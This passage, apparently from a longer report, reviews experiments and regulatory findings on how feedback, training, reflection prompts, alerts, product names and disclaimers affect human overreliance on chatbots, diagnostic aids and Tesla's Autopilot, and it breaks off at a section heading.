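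The fourth experiment suggests that dampening has to reduce trust that starts high. Some participants talked to a chatbot and others to a human advisor, and all received feedback. In the first conversation, before the advisors had any track record, chatbots persuaded 83% of the people they disagreed with, and human advisors persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, chatbots that had been right half the time persuaded 55%, compared with 90% for those that had always been right. Participants also felt more confident about these questions and were somewhat better at judging individual answers. They accepted 78% of the chatbots' right advice and 63% of their wrong advice, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

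Jones and colleagues give several reasons why real users seldom get such feedback. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear, and they have many causes. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer. Programmers can get feedback sooner, because some mistakes show up within seconds of running the chatbot's code.

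Someone can deliberately give users feedback. For example, a hospital can tell its doctors the outcomes of cases on which a program advised them. But feedback has to reach people in a form they can use for their next decision. Most of the fire volunteers knew that their robot had got lost, but they may not have seen a connection between finding a meeting room and finding an exit. When users have to seek out feedback themselves, success makes them less likely to do so, as it did on the imaginary safari.

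## Training and reflection on a system's past errors

People who use a system for real work often learn about its mistakes too late, if at all. An instructor can show them mistakes beforehand, when errors have no consequences. This training may show only that the system sometimes fails, or it may also show in which situations it fails, so that people can limit their distrust to those situations.

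### Practice with a faulty diagnostic aid

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied training with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits, but occasionally a valve blocks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then shows its reading for ten seconds.

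In one of the group's early experiments, some participants saw the aid name the wrong fault during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who saw wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they paid no more attention than the others when the aid reported no fault. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), a later paper on the same simulation, reports that about one participant in five still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five of the 24 participants, too few to show whether the training prevented this error.

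In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) summarize the early experiment and then test a different kind of failure, in which the aid misses faults. They told all the participants, who were engineering students, that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the rest, the aid worked perfectly.

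The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and, at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only heard about failures | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

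Experiencing missed alarms made students watch for more of them, but it did not improve how they handled diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group.

So the students learned where the aid failed, at least well enough to tell its functions apart. They doubted whichever function they had seen fail, through either missed alarms or wrong diagnoses. Lee and See would call this trust highly specific. It is sensible if only the function that failed in training is weak, but here both were. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function.

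The table also suggests that training mainly protected people against the first failure. Students who had only heard about failures noticed a missed alarm almost as often as the others once they had already experienced one in the test. The first failure matters a great deal on a spacecraft, but much less in a job where small failures are common and harmless.

### A single early failure

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same simulation to examine how the effects of a failure develop over time. All 88 students were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

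| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The combined difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three people who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had.

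The evidence is stronger that the early failure had a lasting effect on checking. Over the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Trust among those who had seen it fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they checked just as much while it recovered. If trust had been measured only by questionnaire, the effect of the failure would have seemed to be wearing off.

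Some students opened a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent such errors. The Berlin results suggest that seeing a failure can make them rarer, which is consistent with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

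These experiments also favored training because the operators could find out whether a diagnosis was right. They had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. In a companion experiment described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 13 of 14 people working without the aid correctly identified a fault that the aid misdiagnosed for others. Here, more checking should expose wrong diagnoses and confirm right ones, so the main drawback of lower trust is the extra time spent checking. However, the figures above cover only wrong diagnoses, so they don't show whether people kept accepting the right ones.

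### Debugging an AI system

It is much harder to check whether someone invented a hotel review. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI program's verdict and then gave a final answer. The program highlighted the ten words that most influenced its verdict. It was right about eight of the ten reviews in each of two sets.

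Between the two sets, 177 participants debugged the program on eight more reviews. They said whether its verdict was correct and adjusted the highlights where they thought it had misread a word. Afterwards they learned whether the verdict had been right and which adjustments they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

He and colleagues expected debugging to help people tell good advice from bad. Among those who did it, the averages moved the other way.

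| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer | 36% | 39% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

Before debugging, participants were barely better than chance at deciding which advice to accept, and they did not improve afterward. The changes in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the fall in correct answers was.

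It is less clear that debugging caused the fall in reliance. When He and colleagues compared all the groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant difference in the change in reliance. Participants may have relied on the program less in the second set for another reason, such as fatigue, since sessions averaged 51 minutes. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that this exercise helps, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker.

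#### Whether the order of errors matters

People relied less on the program, He and colleagues suspect, because they saw its weaknesses early. To test this, the researchers had varied the order of the debugging tasks. Some participants saw the program's correct verdicts first and its wrong ones last, others saw the reverse, and the rest saw the tasks in random order.

Participants who saw the wrong verdicts first became less willing to accept correct advice. They switched to it 43% of the time before debugging and 29% afterwards, while their acceptance of wrong advice hardly changed (41% and 39%). They also lowered their estimate of the program's score from 6.0 out of 10 to 5.6. Participants who saw the correct verdicts first raised their estimate slightly, from 5.9 to 6.1. In the second set, 14 of these participants matched or beat the program's accuracy without always agreeing with it,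 compared with 9 in each of the other debugging groups. But 11 people did so in the smaller group that had not debugged anything. The differences between orders were not statistically significant, and the explanation remains a conjecture.

It is also slightly odd, because everyone had already judged ten reviews with the program's help. Their first impression of it could not have come from the debugging tasks, although those tasks were the first to show them whether it was right.

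The number of errors people saw may matter as much as their order. Half of the verdicts in the debugging exercise were wrong, compared with a fifth in the real task, so anyone who took the exercise as a fair sample would conclude that the program was right only half the time. Participants' estimates did not fall nearly that far. But even before debugging, they thought the program was right about 6 times out of 10, when it was right 8 times, so on average they had no overtrust to correct.

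The Berlin students also saw a failure early, and they responded by checking more. The hotel participants could not do the same, because rereading a review does not reveal who wrote it. When they began to doubt the program, they could only fall back on their own judgment, which was usually worse.

#### Knowing where a program fails

He and colleagues wanted the exercise to teach participants that the program's advice is not always correct and that its highlights are not always informative. Both lessons are about the program in general. Participants may have learned something about which words suggest a fake review, but the exercise did not identify any kind of review that the program was especially likely to get wrong.

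People can decide better when to rely on a program if they know where it tends to make mistakes. In an invented example, a program judges 100 reviews and gets 80 right, while a person working alone would get 60% right on reviews of any kind. If the person knows only that the program makes mistakes, they do best to accept every verdict and score 80, because rejecting verdicts at random would lower their expected score. But suppose they learn that 15 of the program's 20 mistakes are on the 25 shortest reviews. The program gets only 10 of those right, and the person would get 15. By judging the short reviews themselves and following the program on the other 75, where it gets 70 right, they would score 85.

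A person with good information about each case can do even better, as the Berlin operators could. Someone without that information who learns only that a program that outperforms them makes mistakes is better off disregarding that fact.

### A short lesson for Estonian students

A lesson can describe a system's mistakes in some detail and still leave people unable to tell which answers to doubt. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian 12th-grade students eight mathematics and logic puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The students could accept the answer or reject it and choose from four others.

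Nineteen of the students had first spent about four minutes reading a lesson. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts and checking facts, and included screenshots of faulty reasoning and invented history. The other 17 read only the opening part, a general introduction to ChatGPT and its uses.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 81% | 63% |
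| Accepted wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Difference between the two rates | 25 points | 14 points |

The lesson nearly doubled what Puppart and Aru call underreliance, from 19% to 37%. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overreliance was not.

Puppart and Aru find the rise in underreliance hard to explain. They argue that a general aversion to ChatGPT should also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But the experiment had too few students to rule out such an aversion. A rough 95% interval for the change in overreliance, calculated from their figures, runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The lesson may have made students more suspicious of every answer, even though the effect was clear only for correct ones.

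The extra suspicion hurt students' performance because rejecting a right answer left only four wrong options. Rejecting a wrong answer helped only if the student then found the right one, which happened in just 22 of 69 cases. If both groups were equally good at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, students who read the full lesson would have solved an average of about 3.2 puzzles out of 8, compared with about 3.8 for those who read only the introduction.

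The students probably knew that ChatGPT could be wrong. Those who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Knowing that ChatGPT makes errors was not enough for students to spot them. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's reasoning gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

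The lesson taught students that ChatGPT can fail at mathematics and logic. This might have helped them trust it less with a puzzle than with, say, a translation. But all eight tasks were puzzles, so students had equal reason to doubt every answer. The lesson also taught that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable, which is a good reason to be careful but doesn't help students choose which answers to reject.

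Students who spent longer on their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. These are only correlations, and harder puzzles may have slowed some students down, but the results don't suggest that more thought alone improved their judgment.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which other short texts worked better. A five-minute lesson by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin reduced overreliance with a short text warning people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. The warning gave readers some idea of where to expect errors, which the Estonian lesson could not do because its puzzles were so similar. This may explain the better result, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and the Estonian one was small. The Estonian experiment also excluded five students who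 had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. A school that assigned the same text would have such students too, so the text's average effect there, good or bad, would probably be weaker.

Lessons built on examples also go out of date. The puzzle answers came from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in 2024. A student who remembers its mistakes may keep doubting a later model on tasks that the newer model handles well, and may not expect any new mistakes it makes.

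### Prompts to reflect and to remember

The effects of training have to last until the system makes a mistake, but a prompt to reflect can appear while someone is working. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built a writing program that continuously shows people how much of an AI's suggestion they have adopted.

In an experiment by Welzel and Vincent, 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, with an AI suggestion available for at least one. People who saw a fully written answer produced text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions and ruled out misleading content, so this was not overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong output, and writers who borrowed from a good suggestion may have been using it well.

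Four undergraduates then tried the new program on a topic of their choice while thinking aloud. Welzel and Vincent report that the program seemed to make the students more aware of how they were using the AI's text. A trial with four people and no comparison group can show that the idea is worth pursuing, but not that the program changes how often people accept wrong suggestions. The program also measures the writer's behavior rather than the AI's accuracy. Someone who learns that a paragraph closely matches the AI's version may rewrite it without noticing that it contains a false date.

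A prompt could ask users to recall one of the AI's earlier mistakes before they accept a new answer. For example, a program that summarizes contracts might ask a lawyer, "When did a summary last leave something out?" Researchers seem to have hardly tested this kind of prompt. In studies of related methods, they usually tell people about the AI's errors instead of asking them to remember some. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one experiment, with three kinds of task, in which people were given written descriptions of patterns in an AI's failures.

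Recalling a system's past errors could help. On the imaginary safari, most of the effect of seeing a robot prepare food badly was gone after a week of successes, and a reminder might have preserved it. But a prompt that asks only about mistakes gives people a biased sample, much like the debugging exercise in which half of the verdicts were wrong. If a contract program has produced 95 good summaries and 5 bad ones, a lawyer who thinks back to a bad one every morning could easily come to believe that they are frequent. Asking what the bad summaries had in common would probably be better. If all five involved contracts with long appendices, the lawyer would know which summaries to check.

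A fair test of reflection on past errors would compare people who recall a system's mistakes with people who recall its successes or nothing, and measure how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. The participants would need to have noticed the mistakes. Many chatbot users have not noticed any, and asking them to recall one may increase their trust, because they may take their failure to think of one as evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

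## Driver assistance: instructions, alerts and product names

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and take over whenever the car can't handle a situation. Drivers may have only a few seconds to use what they have learned about the system's limits.

Engineers call this Level 2. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, and the driver can do something else until the car prompts them to take over. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, define overtrust as trusting the car with a task that it can't perform at that moment. The same confidence can therefore be justified on a clear highway and become overtrust when a parked truck comes into view.

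### What drivers learn before they set off

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction matters*, tested whether introductory information changes how people use an automated car. Forty people took a 17-minute highway drive in a Level 3 car. Some received an introduction meant to raise trust in the car, and the rest one meant to lower it. Participants had a side task between traffic situations, which let the researchers measure where they looked.

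The introductions had a medium-sized effect on reported trust. People given the trust-promoting version looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at the side task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they did so 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group, and their smallest margin before a collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 50.

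The experiment had no group that received neutral information, so we can't tell whether the cautious introduction made people safer or the enthusiastic one made them less safe.

The drive also included two situations in which taking over was optional, which could have shown whether the cautious introduction made people interfere needlessly. According to the paper's abstract, the group with *promoted* trust had 3.65 times the odds of overruling the car in one situation and 5 times in the other. People who trusted the car more would be expected to overrule it less, so the abstract may be misworded. If it is correct, lowering trust did not lead to more unnecessary take-overs.

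All this happened within 17 minutes of the introduction. A car's owner may drive it for years, and the introduction's effect may fade in that time. On the imaginary safari, most of the effect of a discouraging video had gone after a week of success.

### Knowing a limit and expecting a failure

Even much fuller instructions may not be enough for a half-hour drive. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each participant's car followed another around a test track for 30 minutes, in most cases without trouble. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a curve, 14 seconds before reaching it.

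In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only short instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself for an obstacle. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and the researchers did more to prepare the drivers. A display reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long. Some read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. Others had half an hour of training, in which they were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of the trained drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

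| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Training | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The reminders changed where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. None of the drivers who had read the manual looked away for more than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers in these two experiments still crashed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Most of those who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel were holding it in the last 15 seconds.

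Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed told the researchers that they had realized too late that they needed to act. They had learned that the car does not detect objects on the road, but to use this rule they had to recognize within seconds that it applied to what was ahead and predict that the car would not brake. For half an hour they had felt the car slow down correctly behind the one in front, so it was natural to wait a moment to see whether it would do so again. By the time they could tell that it wouldn't, they had little time left to steer.

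Some drivers hit the garbage bag even after seeing the car fail in another way. Fifteen minutes before the drivers with the manual reached the bag, their car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. Similarly, the Berlin students learned to doubt only the function they had seen fail.

Attention still mattered. In the last five seconds, about six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. The drivers who crashed also reported much higher trust than the others (6.2 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale), but they gave these ratings after the crash, and some may have been explaining their inaction. Wagner and colleagues suspected the same of the volunteers who followed a robot through smoke. A safety driver was also on board, and some participants said that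 hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous.

The instructions may still have prevented some crashes. No group without instructions faced the obstacle in a car that failed to brake, so we don't know how many of those drivers would have crashed. In the first experiment, only one driver in 30 took the wheel and steered before the car started to brake. This suggests that more than 28% might have crashed without the instructions, although the car braked with two seconds left and other drivers may have been about to act.

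Drivers may also be unable to use what they know. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulated car braked suddenly for no reason. The 32 drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 failed to do so. Half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in real owner's manuals.

#### Information that keeps trust steady

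Telling people about malfunctions doesn't necessarily lower their trust. *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments with a simulated car that could drive and overtake on a highway by itself. In the second, with 47 people, about half learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. They also practiced with a malfunction in which the car slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Some in each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive.

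| Average trust (1–7) | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

The detailed information did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive, when the two groups averaged 5.2 and 5.3. Later, it seems to have reduced the malfunction's effect on trust. This resembles the trust resilience that de Visser and colleagues predicted, but without the initial fall in trust. The same was true of the drone that stated its certainty.

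The evidence for it is fairly weak. Only 12 informed and 11 uninformed people experienced the malfunction, and Kraus and colleagues tested whether trust dipped within each group but didn't test whether the dips differed in size. The informed group had heard about malfunctions and also practiced with one, so either could explain the difference.

Keeping trust steady was reasonable here, because the car detected its own fault and stopped safely, as the informed drivers had been told it would. It would be less reasonable in a car that might drive into a stationary object without warning. The uninformed drivers soon regained their trust, as did the drivers in the first experiment, so a single harmless malfunction may do little to correct overtrust. Kraus and colleagues measured trust only with questionnaires, so we don't know whether the informed drivers would have been better at taking over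 control.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In 2016, a driver using Autopilot died when his car drove beneath a truck crossing the highway. In the 37 minutes before the crash, he had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds, according to the official investigation that Liu and Hiraoka cite.

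The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation of that crash without seeking a recall, but it criticized Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, according to AgriNews (2023). The car checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, but some found the check easy to fool. In 2021, after more Teslas crashed into emergency vehicles parked on highways, NHTSA began a new investigation.

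#### The regulator's finding

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, whether or not it caused the crash. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant, or the evidence was unclear.

In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of these were fatal. For 109 of the 211, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with at least ten. In a separate analysis of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. They had all met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged.

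NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not engaged enough in driving and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep their attention on it. Many had probably looked away, but the estimates measure how long the hazard was in view, not whether the driver saw it. Victor and colleagues found that some people look at an obstacle and wait for the car to deal with it. An alert that monitors only hands or eyes would not detect that these drivers had misjudged what the car would do. The analysis also covers only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers intervened successfully or took over unnecessarily.

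The controls were part of the problem. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which the warnings were meant to encourage. NHTSA also counted 111 crashes in which drivers seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer while the cruise control kept running. Those drivers needed to know which functions were on, and lower trust would have helped only if it made them watch more closely.

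#### The added alerts

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a free software update. In its recall report, as quoted in webBikeWorld's *Tesla troubles NHTSA finds defective Autosteer in over 2 million models*, Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation. But in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, Tesla accepts that in certain circumstances the existing controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It presented the new controls as further encouragement for drivers to keep supervising.

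According to AutoInformed, the changes varied with the car's hardware. They included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and additional checks when drivers switched it on, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic controls such as stoplights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

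These changes should work in different ways. A larger reminder to pay attention doesn't help drivers judge whether the car can handle the next bend. A check that appears when someone uses Autosteer on an ordinary street is more informative because it alerts them to conditions in which the feature may be less capable. Suspending access directly reduces reliance by preventing drivers from using the feature, but they may still trust it as much as before.

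Alerts can also be wrong. Autopilot users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) complained of alerts to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. An alert that often interrupts careful drivers gives them a reason to ignore it, much as people may stop noticing a message that a chatbot repeats under every answer. A more serious false alarm can lead drivers to stop using the system. One driver said he did not use it for about a month after his car braked hard for no reason on a clear highway, cutting its speed by about half.

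#### Crashes after the update

By April 2024, NHTSA had opened a formal query into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes involving updated cars, with no reported injuries. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the camera inside the car covered, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

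The 20 crashes are weak evidence about the update's effect. They happened within about four months and fell into three categories (hitting something ahead, losing grip on the road, and accidentally switching off Autosteer). In roughly a year before the recall, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same categories. That is 18 a month before the recall and 5 a month after the update, but the later figure covers only updated cars and the crashes that NHTSA had identified so far. To compare the rates, one would also need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update.

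Tesla's records can't easily settle the matter either. The company automatically receives data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Even a reliably measured fall in crashes wouldn't show whether drivers were supervising Autopilot better or using it less.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the new software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many drivers have turned on the optional part of the update or how drivers respond to the alerts.

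NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, a more extensive Tesla system that drivers must also supervise. It upgraded this investigation in March 2026 after nine crashes linked to poor visibility. Tesla's attempted fix might have prevented only three of them, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well the updated software detects worsening visibility and how it then warns the driver.

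Such a warning would be more useful than a general reminder because it would appear when the car's sensors were impaired. But if the software doesn't detect that glare has blinded a camera, drivers may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the sensors are working.

In October 2026, Lambert reported another fatal crash in which driver assistance was on, according to Tesla's data (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). That alone doesn't show what caused the crash or whether the driver was watching the road.

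### What a name promises

Drivers have usually heard the product's name before they see any of these alerts. NHTSA argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally chose more modest words, such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

An aircraft's autopilot also needs pilots to supervise it, so the name "Autopilot" is accurate for someone who knows how airliners fly. But overtrust depends on what ordinary buyers take the name to mean. NHTSA compared Tesla with its competitors on many points at once, including steering controls and driver monitoring, so the comparison can't show how much the name contributed to crashes. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, introductory information changed where people looked and how quickly they took over.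 A name could plausibly have an effect too, though an introduction can give far more information than one word. Months of driving may also outweigh a first impression, although drivers keep hearing the name for as long as they own the car.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising, saying that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled buyers. Tesla replied that the department had known about both names for years without objecting. In December 2025, the department ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend the company's license to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the license.

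Unlike adding another warning, changing a product name that inflates trust removes a cause of the problem and doesn't interrupt careful drivers. But the change may reduce sales, which gives the company a reason to resist it, and people who bought their cars under the old name may keep their old expectations. A modest name, like a disclaimer, also stays the same in every driving situation. Drivers can infer from "Assist" that they need to stay involved, but not that the car may fail to brake for a fire truck parked in its lane.

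## Warnings and disclaimers that an AI can be wrong

Chatbots come with general reminders to be careful. ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" whether someone has asked it for a recipe or a diagnosis. A disclaimer like this is easy to add, but it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### A disclaimer and two alternatives

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other interventions. They gave 400 people recruited online four questions each. Two were difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with five options each. The other two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered, read advice the researchers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. By design, the advice was about as likely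 to be bad as good. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a sentence reminding them to verify it, because the chatbot might not know their full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth group got advice that left out the answer. On the reasoning questions, it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars, it stopped before the last step of the calculation.

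The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the true number than the participant's own estimate, and as accepted if the participant moved more than halfway toward it.

| | Reasoning: right advice accepted | Reasoning: wrong advice accepted | Jars: right advice accepted | Jars: wrong advice accepted |
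|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the reasoning questions, all three intervention groups accepted wrong advice less often. Those who saw highlighted words or had to work out the answer also accepted right advice less often, though not significantly so. Only the disclaimer group accepted right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Neither change was clearly significant by itself (p = .2 for right advice and .05 for wrong advice), but a ratio that combines them improved significantly (p = .04). No intervention significantly improved this ratio on the jar task.

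That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio for three interventions on the reasoning questions, and again on the jars under three definitions of accepting advice, which makes 12 comparisons. They followed a plan registered in advance and did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the interventions did anything and the 12 tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one result below .05. (The tests overlap, so the real figure is probably lower.)

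No intervention significantly changed people's final accuracy. Across all the groups, correct answers to the reasoning questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it, while the average error on the jars stayed close to 46% of the true number. This is compatible with the better acceptance rates in the disclaimer group. By a rough calculation, those rates would give only about four more correct answers per hundred, and each group answered only about 200 reasoning questions, too few to detect so small a gain. Many people also started with a wrong answer, and if they switched to a different wrong answer, Bo and colleagues counted it as overreliance even though it didn't lower their accuracy.

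It is not obvious why a fixed disclaimer would help people judge particular answers. It may have prompted them to check the advice. They could check a reasoning question, which contains everything needed to answer it, but not a photograph in which most of the beans are hidden. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent hardly any more time on the advice than the control group did.

Leaving out the answer took much more time and had a clearer drawback. On the jar task, the share of people who moved their estimates at all toward correct advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some may have been satisfied with their own estimate or decided that the arithmetic was not worth a few cents.

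### How the ratio can mislead

Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. A ratio of 1 means that people accepted both equally often, and so showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. On the reasoning questions, the ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 in the disclaimer group.

But people can raise this ratio by accepting very little advice, right or wrong. Suppose someone accepts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.5. After a warning, they accept 30% and 15%, a ratio of 2. If they disagree with the machine on 100 yes-or-no questions and the machine is right on half, their correct answers fall from 60 to an average of 57.5. If the machine is right on 80, their correct answers fall from 60 to 41.

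The ratio rises, but the difference between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. That difference determines accuracy when right and wrong advice are equally common. The jar results show a similar but less extreme pattern if only people who adopted the advice almost completely count as accepting it. The ratio was 1.91 in the disclaimer group and 1.45 in the control group, but the difference between the two acceptance rates was almost the same in both groups, at 18 points with the disclaimer and 15 without it.

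Signal detection theory separates people's ability to judge advice from their general willingness to accept it. It converts the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice into positions on a normal curve and measures ability as the distance between them. In the invented example, this distance is 0.51 both before and after the warning, so the person judges advice as well as before but is more reluctant to accept it.

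The disclaimer's result on the reasoning questions passes both checks. The difference between acceptance rates was 27 points in the disclaimer group and 10 in the control group, and the distance on the normal curve was 0.70 in the disclaimer group and 0.26 in the control group. If these figures are right, the disclaimer made people more selective. The main reason for doubt is that the result rests on two questions per person and one marginal p-value among many.

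### Disclaimers in a classroom and a medical school

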